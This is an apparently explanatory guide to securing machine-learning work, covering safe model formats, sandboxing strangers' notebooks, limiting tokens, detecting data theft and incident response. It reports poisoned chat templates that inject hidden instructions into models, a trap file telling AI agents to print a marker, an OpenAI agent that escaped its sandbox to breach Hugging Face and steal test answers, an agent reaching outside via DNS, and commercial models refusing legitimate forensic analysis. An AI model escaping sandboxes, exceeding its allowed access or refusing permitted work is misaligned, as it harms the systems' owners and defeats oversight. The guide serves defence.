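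**Models are safer to load in a weights-only format.** The best-known one, safetensors, stores the weights with their names and shapes, and has no instruction for calling a function. For older files, PyTorch's `torch.load` has a `weights_only` setting, on by default since version 2.6, which blocks most of what a pickle can do. A reader who follows a tutorial's instruction to turn it off is trusting the file completely. Either the format or the setting would have blocked the reverse shells on Hugging Face, assuming the loader had no flaw.

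A safe file format doesn't protect against other files in the same repository. These may include ordinary Python code, as they did in the fake OpenAI release that HiddenLayer found. In Hugging Face's `transformers` library, the setting `trust_remote_code=True` lets a model's repository supply code that runs on the user's computer, so a repository can run harmful code even if its weights are safe.

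The weights may also have been tampered with, as in PoisonGPT, and some formats carry text that affects the model's behaviour. GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers, includes a chat template, which arranges the user's messages into the text that the model receives. Researchers from Pillar Security and Fujitsu showed that a poisoned template can add hidden instructions when a chosen phrase or topic comes up (CS0064). According to MITRE, they tested the attack on 18 models. The attack leaked private data and put the attacker's code into software that the models wrote, without any change to the weights. The template is readable text, so a user can compare it with the original publisher's version before loading the file.

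## Running an unfamiliar notebook in isolation

Every check on a notebook, package or model can miss something, so before running a stranger's notebook, it's safest to assume that it contains a payload and ask what the payload could reach. On the data scientist's laptop, it could reach her files, saved passwords and cloud keys, her company's internal network and any server on the internet. It could also leave files for other programs to run later.

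*Python Security* explains that Python has no internal barrier between trusted and untrusted code, so the barrier has to come from outside Python. A reply in the Jupyter forum thread *How to control code executed in Jupyter Notebook* makes the same point about notebooks. There are too many ways around any filter on the code, so the practical option is to restrict the process that runs it.

### Five places to run it

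A Python virtual environment is a folder that keeps one project's packages apart from another's. Code inside one can still read login keys and environment variables and connect to any server, according to the documentation for *h5i senv*, a tool that adds a sandbox to such environments.

A container gives a program its own view of the files, the network and other running programs. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) describes three flaws in runc, the software Docker uses by default to start containers. These flaws could give a malicious container control of the host. Versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 of runc fixed them.

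Containers that use an NVIDIA GPU normally need the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, part of which runs on the host with high privileges. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* reports that a malicious container could take over the host through a flaw in toolkit versions up to 1.17.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists another serious flaw in the toolkit, published in July 2026. An attacker would normally need to control the container's settings or its image (the files it starts from) to exploit the runc flaws or the one Wiz found. The data scientist can avoid much of that risk by building her own image instead of using one from the tutorial's author.

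A virtual machine has its own operating system, so code has to escape through the software that imitates the hardware. This is usually a stronger barrier, but Anthropic notes that its strength depends heavily on the quality of that software. Virtual machines can also start quickly, in under 125 milliseconds with a stripped-down design called Firecracker.

A throwaway cloud machine is a rented virtual machine that the user deletes after use. A hosted notebook runs on a similar machine that the provider sets up. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, Colab runs code in a virtual machine private to the user's account and deletes it after a period of inactivity. The company version, Colab Enterprise, deletes its default machines after 18 hours. Google Cloud's *Runtimes and runtime templates* shows that these machines have internet access by default and let the notebook use the cloud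 credentials of whoever runs it. An unfamiliar notebook should run on a machine with both settings turned off.

| Where the notebook runs | What separates it from the user's computer | Common failure | Inconvenience | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python environment | Nothing | Code reads files and keys directly | Almost none | Yes |
| Container | Restrictions within one operating system | Shared folders, flaws in container software | Some setup | Yes, with an extra component |
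| Virtual machine | A separate operating system | Shared folders, flaws in virtual machine software | More memory and setup | Often not on a laptop |
| Throwaway cloud machine | A separate operating system on rented hardware | Cloud credentials within reach | Rent, setup and uploads | Yes, at extra cost |
| Hosted notebook | The provider's virtual machine | Connected drives, credentials on by default | Time limits | Often, but free access isn't guaranteed |

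A virtual machine is a sensible minimum for running a stranger's notebook, and a throwaway cloud machine is often the easiest way to add a GPU. Neither is certain to contain malicious code. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites an AI agent system at OpenAI that used a chain of flaws to escape its sandbox and hack Hugging Face.

Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used AI coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran their agents in a sandbox. Common complaints included moving files in and out and setting everything up from scratch. The survey was informal, recruited partly through Prasakis's own contacts, and didn't ask about notebooks. Still, it suggests that many staff won't build a safe machine by hand each time, so a company should give them a script that does it.

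### A safe setup, step by step

Suppose the data scientist wants to try another tutorial that trains a text classifier on a GPU. She rents a machine from Amazon's cloud service, AWS.

1. She opens a separate cloud account that contains nothing else and starts a new machine in it. If the payload takes over the machine, it finds no company servers or storage there. She runs Jupyter as an ordinary user without administrator rights, which makes it harder for the notebook's code to change the machine's settings.

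2. She gives the machine no cloud permissions and turns off the credential service. When an AWS machine has a role, which is a set of permissions, programs on it can automatically get temporary credentials for that role from a local address. AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options* explains how to disable this service, whose main address is `169.254.169.254`. Requiring a token for each request isn't enough, because code on the machine can ask for the token too. The machine may need the service when it first starts, so she turns it off after logging in.

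3. She keeps all her other credentials off the machine. She doesn't log in to GitHub or Hugging Face there, and she connects without forwarding her own login keys, which would let code on the machine use them.

4. She installs the packages from a pinned list and downloads the public model, then removes the notebook's own installation commands. No private data is on the machine yet, so a malicious installer has none to steal.

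5. She blocks all egress, using the cloud provider's firewall so that code on the machine can't switch the block off. If the notebook needs a particular website, she allows that host through a proxy, a relay on another machine that checks where each request is going.

6. She tests the block with a few lines of harmless code:

```python
import socket

def test(name, action):
    try:
        action()
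        print(name, "works")
    except OSError:
        print(name, "fails")

test("Name lookup", lambda: socket.gethostbyname("example.com"))
test("Connection", lambda: socket.create_connection(("1.1.1.1", 443), 3))
```

7. When both tests fail, she copies in 200 invented emails. If the tutorial needed real ones, she would copy the fewest that would do, with names and account details removed. She doesn't connect her home folder or a cloud drive, so the payload can read only what she has chosen to risk.

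8. She runs the notebook, collects the results and deletes the machine. Cleaning it would be less reliable, because `.pth` files aren't the only startup files that a package can leave behind. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* describes another, `sitecustomize.py`.

The test in step 6 takes a minute and is worth running. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a sandbox that didn't properly block the network when its list of allowed domains was empty, which is the setting a cautious user would choose. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

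Name lookups (DNS) need their own test because they can carry data out even when ordinary connections fail. The `torchtriton` attack sent data out this way. A cloud firewall may not filter lookups that go to the provider's own name server. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) cites a case from September 2026 in which an OpenAI research agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot from a training sandbox. Ghosh's sandbox has no network card, and the host looks up names for it.

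The same sequence can be used on a Linux laptop. *Isolating Python and Jupyter using firejail* (2025) describes a setup that installs packages with network access but without the project's data, then runs Jupyter with the data but without network access. During the second stage, the notebook can't change the package folder, where it could otherwise hide private data and send it out the next time the user installed something. Firejail relies on the laptop's own operating system to enforce these restrictions, so it is a weaker barrier than a virtual machine.

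### Small conveniences that undo the setup

A shared folder saves copying files back and forth, but it lets the notebook read everything in the folder, including any keys, even if the folder is read-only. Ghosh's sandbox leaves out common credential files, such as `.env` and SSH keys, when it copies a project.

If the notebook can write to the folder, it may not need to escape the sandbox to do harm. Pillar Security's *The sandbox let me edit a venv and something else ran it* describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor. An AI agent in Cursor's sandbox could replace the Python program in a project's virtual environment. An editor extension outside the sandbox then ran the replacement when checking the Python version.

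If a notebook needs a private model from Hugging Face, it's safer to download the model elsewhere and copy it onto the isolated machine than to put an access token there. According to Hugging Face's *User access tokens*, an ordinary read token covers every private repository that the user can read, including those of their organisation.

If the notebook has to call a paid service, a proxy outside the machine can hold the API key and add it to each request. The payload could still run up a bill while the notebook is running, but it couldn't steal the key and use it later.

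Data can also leave through an allowed host if anyone can upload to it. Suppose the data scientist allows `github.com` so that the notebook can fetch code. The payload can contain the attacker's own GitHub token and use it to upload her data to the attacker's account, so keeping her credentials off the machine doesn't prevent this. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) gives other examples, including the package site npm and Google Forms, where just opening a prepared link can submit data.

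Wildcards, which allow every address with the same ending, are even riskier. For example, `*.amazonaws.com` covers both the company's storage and storage that an attacker rents from AWS. Allowing only the exact address fixes this, but it doesn't help with GitHub or Google Forms, where the attacker and the victim use the same address. It is usually best to download what the notebook needs first and then allow no hosts.

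A sandbox's default settings also need checking. Docker's *Network policies* describes virtual machines that by default block private networks and the cloud credential address but allow the rest of the internet. The setting that blocks everything except named hosts is called "denylist mode", a name many people would expect to mean that only the named hosts are blocked.

### What a stolen token exposes

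Sometimes a token has to be on the machine, for example because a dataset is too large to copy in advance. Suppose a company stores 40 datasets, totalling 2 terabytes, and the notebook needs one of 5 gigabytes. A payload steals the token and can copy data at 100 megabits per second. Copying the one dataset takes

$$\frac{5 \times 8{,}000 \text{ megabits}}{100 \text{ megabits per second}} = 400 \text{ seconds}$$

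| | Year-long, full-access token | One-hour, read-only token for one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Data the thief can read | 2 terabytes | 5 gigabytes |
| Time needed to copy it all | About 44 hours | About 7 minutes |
| Can change or delete data | Yes | No |
| Works the next day | Yes, until it expires or someone cancels it | No |

The one-hour limit does little to protect the dataset, because the thief needs only seven minutes. The limit helps more if someone later finds the token in a saved notebook or a log. The other 39 datasets are safe however long the token lasts, because it doesn't cover them. Read-only access also stops the thief from replacing a model file with a malicious one that the data scientist's colleagues might load.

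Microsoft made a mistake much like the one in the first column. In 2020 its researchers posted a link on GitHub to AI models, and the link contained a token for their whole storage account. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the token gave full control, including the power to delete and overwrite files, and that in 2021 someone extended it to 2051. The account also held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. Microsoft cancelled the token in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. A scanner had flagged the link earlier, but Microsoft (2023) said the system had wrongly marked the finding as a false alarm.

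Microsoft recommends limiting such tokens to as few files as possible and to an hour or less. A one-hour limit would have been impractical for a public download link, so in that case limiting the token to reading the model files would have mattered most. For a notebook, both limits are usually practical. AWS can issue credentials for a role that last from 15 minutes up to a maximum the company sets, with a default of one hour. The user can also narrow the credentials' permissions. Hugging Face offers tokens limited to a single model, and GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes tokens limited to chosen repositories.

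A long training run may need a new token every hour. The program that requests these tokens should run outside the sandbox, because a payload that could request them would have the same access as one with a long-lived token.

### Why a quiet test run proves little

The tutorial may be unsafe to run on the data scientist's laptop even if it runs for an hour in the sandbox, produces a working text sorter and never tries to contact an unexpected server. Malicious code can appear harmless during a test for several reasons.

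A malicious notebook's payload can wait for a certain date or number of runs, or act at random. If it acts in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing nothing in ten tests is $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. If it waits until next month, a hundred tests today will show nothing. Moving the machine's clock forward might expose a simple date-based payload, but not one that gets the date from a server.

The code can also check its surroundings. A machine with no login keys, no network and only 200 emails looks like a test, and a payload that searches for cloud keys may stop when it finds none. A stricter sandbox can therefore make a test less informative, because it removes what the payload was written to find. Adding real keys for realism would defeat the purpose of the sandbox.

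Some payloads need a particular dependency, as the DevGating malware did. Others cause harm in a later project. *venv Injection* describes how someone who can change the packages in an environment can alter the behaviour of any code that runs there afterwards.

If the notebook tries to read login keys or contact an unexplained address, the data scientist has good reason to reject it. Seeing no such attempts doesn't justify moving it to the laptop. If she still wants to use the tutorial, she can keep running it in isolation or write her own version of the few cells she needs.

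### Moving results out

Anything that comes out of the sandbox could be malicious, including files the data scientist expected. She should start the transfer from outside the sandbox, so that the sandbox doesn't need a password for the place where she keeps the results. It's safest to put them in an empty folder rather than straight into a project, where an editor or another program might run them automatically.

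She should take only the files she needs, in formats that don't contain code, such as plain text for scores and tables and PNG for charts. She can leave behind the finished notebook, the virtual environment and any pickle files. She should briefly check even plain tables in a text editor, because a spreadsheet program may treat an entry that begins with `=` as a formula.

If she needs code that the notebook has changed, she can compare it with the original and approve each change. Some sandboxes help with this. An overlay file system stores changes in a separate layer, where she can inspect them before applying or discarding them. Ghosh's sandbox returns changes as a patch, a list of edits to each file, and requires a decision on each file before it writes anything to the real project. A person still has to read the edits, because an approved file can be harmful.

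The trained text sorter needs more care. Even if she saves its weights as safetensors, the notebook could have trained the model to make mistakes that an attacker chose. This may not matter for an experiment with invented emails. Before the company uses the sorter on real customers' messages, she should train it again with code she has inspected, on a machine where the original notebook has never run.

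## Detecting data theft and responding to it

Even a careful team runs some code on machines that hold real keys and data, so it also needs a way to detect theft. Copying a key or a model leaves the original in place, so the first sign of theft is often that someone else is using the copy.

### What thieves take and how they profit

Thieves mainly take credentials, datasets, model weights and computing time from machine learning teams. They can sell private data or use it for blackmail. A copy of a model saves them the cost of training one. They can use stolen computing time to mine cryptocurrency, as attackers did on the exposed Ray clusters (CS0023).

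Credentials are the most useful to a thief because they can give access to the other three, and some are already public. NVIDIA searched 3.5 million public notebooks and Python files for credentials and found some that still worked. A thief could run the same search without writing any malware. In a case that the cloud security firm Sysdig investigated, attackers looked for cloud storage with names typical of AI tools, and the owners had left access keys in public storage.

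Stolen keys can also give access to language models. The attackers in the Laravel case (CS0030) could resell that access at the owners' expense, which security firms call LLMjacking.

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, count at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. The attackers looked for environment variables, especially those that gave access to AI services. One of the platforms, Zeabur, is closing because of its incident.

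Read and McCarthy of Wiz tracked two companies' keys that thieves had stolen from one of these platforms. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested each key with a single request from a home internet address. The request failed with Claude Fable 5.1, then succeeded with the older Opus 5.5. For several days, each key was used for only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that it still worked.

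Four days after the first test, someone used one of the keys to try models from many companies and look up the key's usage limits. Over the next thirty hours, the cloud provider received about 800,000 requests made with the key, roughly 27,000 an hour, until someone shut it off. About 90% succeeded. The key worked in all of the provider's regions, so requests could be spread across them, and the provider's rate limits blocked only about 6%.

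A spending alarm would probably have detected the surge in requests but not the small number that came before it. The keys had previously been used mostly from the platform's own computers, so an alarm for requests from an unfamiliar network could have gone off four days earlier. Two keys are too few to show how thieves usually behave, but the pattern is consistent with a business that collects keys first and uses them once it has customers.

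### From a public warning to stolen keys

In April 2026, attackers began using CVE-2026-39987, a flaw in marimo that didn't require a malicious notebook. marimo's terminal lets users run commands on the server from a browser, but it didn't check whether they had logged in. Anyone who could reach the server could therefore run commands with marimo's permissions.

This timeline combines Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) with the official record of the flaw in GCVE's *CVE-2026-39987* (2026):

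| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 April, 21:50 | A public advisory describes the flaw |
| 9 April, 07:31 | An attacker runs a nine-second test on a server that Sysdig is watching |
| 07:33 | The attacker returns and looks around by hand |
| 07:43 | The attacker connects again |
| 07:44 | The attacker reads a file of cloud keys |
| 07:45 | The attacker leaves |
| 08:57 | The attacker returns and later reads the same file again |
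| 17:16 | The flaw's CVE record becomes public |
| 23 April | CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds the flaw to its list of exploited flaws |

The first attack came 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. The servers were honeypots, decoys that Sysdig had put online for attackers to find, and the keys were fake, so the attacker gained nothing.

Sysdig set up the decoys after the advisory appeared, so it could have missed earlier attacks on real servers. Its headline figure for the theft, under three minutes, covers only the visit in which the attacker took the keys. About 13 minutes passed between the first test and the theft. Sysdig suggests that attackers are using AI to turn advisories into attacks this quickly, but it describes this attacker as exploring by hand.

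Another 125 internet addresses scanned the decoys without attacking. The decoys don't show how many real companies lost keys. CISA's listing may not be independent evidence, because CISA's part of the record links to Sysdig's report.

A company that waited for the CVE record would have heard about the flaw almost ten hours after the first attack. Few companies can update every notebook server overnight, so it's safer to keep these servers off the public internet. Updating to marimo 0.23.15 or later fixes this flaw and the two in notebook metadata.

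### Faster attacks through the same flaw

*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an attack on 10 May that went much further. The attacker began searching a marimo server for keys 30 seconds after connecting. About an hour later, the attacker used the keys to fetch a login key from AWS's service for storing secrets, then used the login key to enter a gateway, a computer through which staff reach an internal network. The attacker copied the company database behind the gateway in less than two minutes. The attack lasted 69 minutes according to Clark's timeline, but less than an hour according to the summary.

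Clark, who works for Sysdig, concludes that an AI agent ran the later stages. The commands included a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", and the attacker guessed the names of database tables instead of looking up all the details first. This evidence is persuasive but indirect. Clark doesn't say whether the systems were decoys.

In September, Sysdig reported that a human attacker had reached a gateway eight seconds after connecting to a marimo server. According to The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026), the attacker connected at 18:57:22, stole an AWS key four seconds later and logged in to the gateway at 18:57:30.

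According to Mascellino (2026), in *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE*, the attacker spent about four hours writing and testing scripts on the server, then ran the finished attack in eight seconds with a single command. The first connection came at 12:52, about six hours before that run. Nobody could have stepped in during the run, but a defender who noticed the earlier visits would have had hours to respond.

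Sysdig had planted a file on this server with instructions for any language model that read it to print a hidden marker. Every AI agent that Sysdig had studied attacking this flaw printed the marker, but the September attacker read the file twice and never did, so defenders can't rely on a trap that catches only AI agents. The trap suggests that the server was a decoy, though neither news report says so.

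### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 involved real systems and took days to stop. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the attacker entered with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets automatically, and this one used two flaws to attack the computer processing it. The attacker then took control of the underlying machine, collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal groups of computers.

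Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's more detailed account from 27 July, which describes two flaws. One let the dataset request files from the processing computer, including its environment variables and the secrets in them, and the other let it run code.

The attacker turned out to be an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on its ability to exploit software flaws. It had escaped OpenAI's sandbox and was apparently trying to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agent's actions from 9 to 13 July.

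The agent obtained several credentials and read five datasets that appeared to be linked to the test. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agent had also gained permission to change source code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. These are Hugging Face's own findings, and noze notes that no outside investigator has publicly confirmed them.

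In its first statement, Hugging Face credited an AI system that sorts security alerts with connecting several of them. In the later account, according to noze, several tools raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them in time. The two accounts are compatible if the system made the connection late. Hugging Face says it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

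### How stolen data leaves

A defender watching the network can usually see where data goes and how much of it there is, but not what it contains, because most traffic is encrypted. All the common exit routes have harmless uses:

| Exit route | What a defender may see | Harmless traffic that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Web upload | A large transfer to one address | Backups, or saving a model to the company's store |
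| Tunnel | A long connection to a service that exposes private machines | A developer showing a demo to a colleague |
| DNS queries | Many long, random-looking names under one domain | Some antivirus and advertising services |
| Trusted cloud or AI service | Traffic to a familiar domain | Most of the team's normal work |

Data theft is hardest to detect when the data leaves through trusted services. The agent at Hugging Face sent its results out through the company's own programming interface and through public datasets. According to noze, it also used public text-sharing sites and more than a hundred single-use addresses at a service for recording web requests. A list of suspicious domains wouldn't have caught much of this, because the domains had good reputations.

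Checking which account a program is using is more useful than checking the domain alone. If a company's training job always uploads to the company's Hugging Face account, an upload from the same machine to a different account is suspicious, even though the domain is the same. The company may need a proxy that can decrypt its own traffic to see the difference.

Counting connections from each internet address has limits too. Clark found that in the May attack, the attacker sent 12 requests for stored secrets in 22 seconds through Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, so the requests came from 11 different addresses. An alarm for many requests from one address would have missed them, but one for many requests with the same key would have had a better chance of catching them.

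Some thefts create no suspicious outgoing connection. In the April attack on marimo, the attacker connected to the server and read the keys on screen. A firewall that blocks outgoing connections normally still lets a server reply to incoming ones. A thief with a cloud key can also copy files directly from the company's cloud storage. The data then never crosses the office network, and only the cloud provider's logs record the copying.

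### Why volume alarms miss stolen keys

An alarm for unusually large transfers can catch the theft of a model, but the most valuable credentials take up very little space. DNS makes the difference especially clear. A DNS query contains a name of limited length, so a thief has to split the data into small pieces. If each query carries 150 bytes, a 4 KB file of keys (4,096 bytes) needs

$$\frac{4{,}096}{150} \approx 27.3$$

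or 28 queries. A 10 GB model needs

$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}{150} \approx 67 \text{ million}$$

Suppose a laptop normally makes 5,000 queries a day and an alarm goes off at 10,000. The 28 queries would raise the total by about half a percent. The thief stealing the model would have to send fewer than 5,000 extra queries a day to stay below the alarm, so the theft would take more than 36 years.

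Web uploads are much faster. These figures assume a connection that can send 100 megabits per second:

| What the thief takes | Size | DNS queries needed | Upload time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file of keys | 4 KB | 28 | Less than a millisecond |
| 10,000 customer emails | 50 MB | About 333,000 | 4 seconds |
| A model | 10 GB | About 67 million | 13 minutes |

The keys would be too small to stand out from ordinary web traffic, and even the emails take up less space than many software updates. An alarm based on traffic volume should detect the transfer of the model, but perhaps only after the transfer is complete. The thief could also send the model at 100 MB a day, which would take 100 days.

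Machine learning teams move large files all the time, so a limit on upload size will often raise false alarms. Comparing each upload with the machine's usual activity works better. A nightly 10 GB upload from a training server to the model store is routine, but the same upload from a data scientist's laptop to an unfamiliar address should be investigated.

DNS alarms can check the names being queried as well as the number of queries. Twenty-eight long, random-looking names under a domain that nobody at the company has used before are unusual even if the total number of queries is normal. If the malware encrypts its DNS queries, as `torchtriton` did, the company won't see them on its own name server, but it can still block or watch for connections to outside DNS services.

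### Signals on the machine

Network traffic gives little warning of a stolen key, so it also helps to watch what programs do on the machine. AlgeriaTech's *The Nine-Hour Window* recommends checking a suspect marimo server for new SSH keys, reads of credential files, traffic to unfamiliar addresses and unexpected programs that marimo started. Elastic, which sells security software, argues that most stages of the Hugging Face intrusion match behaviour that its existing rules are designed to detect.

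A kernel that starts a command shell is one such signal, though in marimo's case the server itself started the shell. Shell launches are rare enough to investigate every time on a server that only answers customers' requests, but they happen on a data scientist's laptop whenever a notebook runs a line such as `!pip install`. Many thefts also don't produce this signal, because Python can read a file and send it out without starting a shell.

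Legitimate programs can also set off alarms on reads of credential files, such as `.env` or `.aws/credentials`. AWS's own tools read `.aws/credentials`, and a backup program may too. An alarm should therefore depend on which program reads the file and whether that program usually does. Keys in the notebook kernel's environment variables are harder to protect this way, because code in the notebook can read them without opening a file.

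Connections to new destinations may also be harmless, since someone trying out a new model might contact five new websites in a morning. They are a much more useful signal on a training server that needs only a few addresses, because each new address there is either a deliberate change or a problem.

Combining signals reduces the false alarms. Suppose a company has 50 notebook machines. On an average day, each one starts four shells, reads a credential file twice and contacts six new destinations. Reporting everything would produce 600 alerts a day. Now divide an eight-hour working day into 96 five-minute periods, and raise an alarm only when all three things happen on the same machine in the same period. If they happen independently, the expected number of false alarms is about

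$$50 \times 96 \times \frac{4}{96} \times \frac{2}{96} \times \frac{6}{96} \approx 0.26$$

a day, or one every four days. The true number would be higher because the events aren't independent. Installing a package, for example, often starts a shell and contacts a new address at the same time. The rule also misses a thief who waits an hour between reading a key and sending it, so the company should keep the individual alerts for later searches, even if nobody reads them every day.

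### Decoy keys

A decoy key is a credential that does nothing except raise an alarm when someone tries to use it. A company might put one in an `.env` file next to the settings a notebook needs. No legitimate program uses it, so almost any attempt to use it means someone has taken the key from the file.

False alarms usually come from inside the company. A scanner that looks for leaked keys may test whether a decoy key works, and so may a curious employee who doesn't know it's a decoy. The security team can avoid most of these alarms by keeping a list of decoys and configuring the scanner to skip them.

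Each machine should have its own decoy key, so that the alarm shows which machine leaked. The key should look real and be stored where a thief would look, but have no permission to read or change anything. The safest place to create it is a separate cloud account with no data.

Thieves often test keys soon after taking them. In the October 2026 cases, the first test came within half an hour and was part of a sweep through keys from several organisations. A thief who tests every key will set off the decoy. If the thief picks one of five keys at random and only one is a decoy, the first test has an 80% chance of raising no alarm.

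A decoy gives a warning only after the theft, when the thief may already have used a real key from the same file. In the September attack, the attacker logged in at the gateway four seconds after reading an AWS key. An alarm that emails someone would have been too slow, but one that automatically disables the real keys on that machine might have limited the damage. The company has to accept that a false alarm would then stop legitimate work.

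### Why deleting the notebook isn't enough

Suppose a decoy key from the data scientist's laptop sets off an alarm at 15:10, 40 minutes after she ran a new tutorial. She might want to delete the notebook, but the kernel could keep running with the malicious code in memory. Deleting the file would also destroy some of the best evidence of what happened, and the stranger would still have the company's cloud key.

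The code may also have left another way in, such as a `.pth` file that runs whenever Python starts. Attackers can do this quickly. *22 Seconds to Compromise* (Jiminez, 2026) describes an intruder on a decoy server who, within 22 seconds of logging in, added an SSH key for later use and changed the administrator's password.

### Isolating the machine and preserving evidence

She first disconnects the laptop from every network but leaves it switched on, because turning it off would erase anything that exists only in memory. For a cloud machine, the security team would change the firewall so that only the investigators can connect, then check that existing connections have closed, because some cloud firewalls apply new rules only to new connections. The team also pauses scheduled jobs that could run the machine's files elsewhere.

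Next the team saves evidence, starting with what will disappear soonest. It records the running programs, open connections and contents of memory, then copies the disk. It also records the notebook's hash and saves a copy without opening the notebook in Jupyter. Because many systems delete old logs automatically, the team copies the DNS, network and cloud logs to an account that the stolen credentials can't reach.

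Copying a whole disk can take hours, and the thief can use the stolen keys from anywhere in the meantime. One person should therefore start revoking credentials while another saves the evidence. If only one person is available, it's better to save the running programs and connections, revoke the most powerful keys, and then finish copying the disk.

A text search of the evidence can miss leaked keys, because attackers often encode what they steal. According to noze, a simple search of the logs at Hugging Face found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding the agent's messages.

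Hugging Face used language models to analyse the logs and says this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

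### Revoking credentials and checking what they were used for

The data scientist revokes her credentials using a computer that has never run the tutorial, because malware on the laptop could steal the replacement keys or take over her logged-in session.

The list should include everything the notebook could have read, even if the logs show it reading only one file. For her, that means the cloud key, her GitHub and Hugging Face tokens, her SSH keys, the passwords saved in her browser and any database passwords in project files. She also signs out of every session, because changing a password doesn't always end open sessions. If a training job depends on a stolen key, letting the job fail is usually better than leaving the key working overnight.

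Sometimes the thief can make new credentials. noze reports that the agent at Hugging Face found a key for signing login tokens and used it to create valid ones. Cancelling those tokens would not have stopped it from making more, so the signing key had to be replaced as well. The agent also used a stolen key for Tailscale, software that links a company's computers in a private network. Such keys are easy to forget because they don't belong to a website or a cloud account.

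The team then checks how each credential was used between the first moment it could have leaked and the moment it stopped working. In this example, the search covers activity from 14:30, when she ran the tutorial, or from earlier if she had already run other code by the same author. Possible signs of misuse include requests from new addresses, new users or keys, changes to permissions, copied files and calls to language models.

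Any system a stolen key could open may contain more keys to steal. In the May attack, the attacker used cloud keys from the notebook server to get a login key, then used the login key to reach the gateway. There the attacker found a database password and used it to copy a table of further keys. The team has to follow such a chain to its end and revoke the credentials at every step.

A thief can copy files without leaving a record in the logs. Some cloud services record changes to storage by default but record who read each file only if the customer turns that on. Without those records, the company should assume that the thief could have copied any file the key could read. More detailed records can rule out the worst case. At Hugging Face, according to noze, network logs showed that the agent had read from one internal database but hadn't copied it in bulk.

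### Rebuilding and verifying data, code and models

The team erases the laptop and reinstalls everything from trusted sources, because it can't be sure of finding every change the malware made. It also needs to fix whatever let the attacker in, or the rebuilt laptop will be just as vulnerable. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and fixed the flaws in its dataset processing. The attack may have begun before the alarm, so a backup is safe to restore only if it dates from before the attack.

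Before anyone uses the project again, the team compares its data, code and models with known hashes. Hugging Face checked its published packages and container images this way, and they matched. On Linux, this command checks every file on a saved list:

```
sha256sum --check known-hashes.txt
```

The list must predate the attack and have been stored where the attacker couldn't change it. The command reports changed or missing files but ignores new ones, so it would miss a malicious script added to the folder. The team therefore also compares the file names in the folder with those on the list.

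Some files will have changed for ordinary reasons. For code, the team can review each change since the last version it trusts and ask the named author about it. For data, the team can restore the last verified copy and add later records again from their original source.

Models trained after the attack began are harder to check. A hash recorded at the end of training shows only that the file hasn't changed since then, and the attacker could have altered the data or the code before then. If the data scientist's email sorter finished training that afternoon, she should retrain it from verified data and code.
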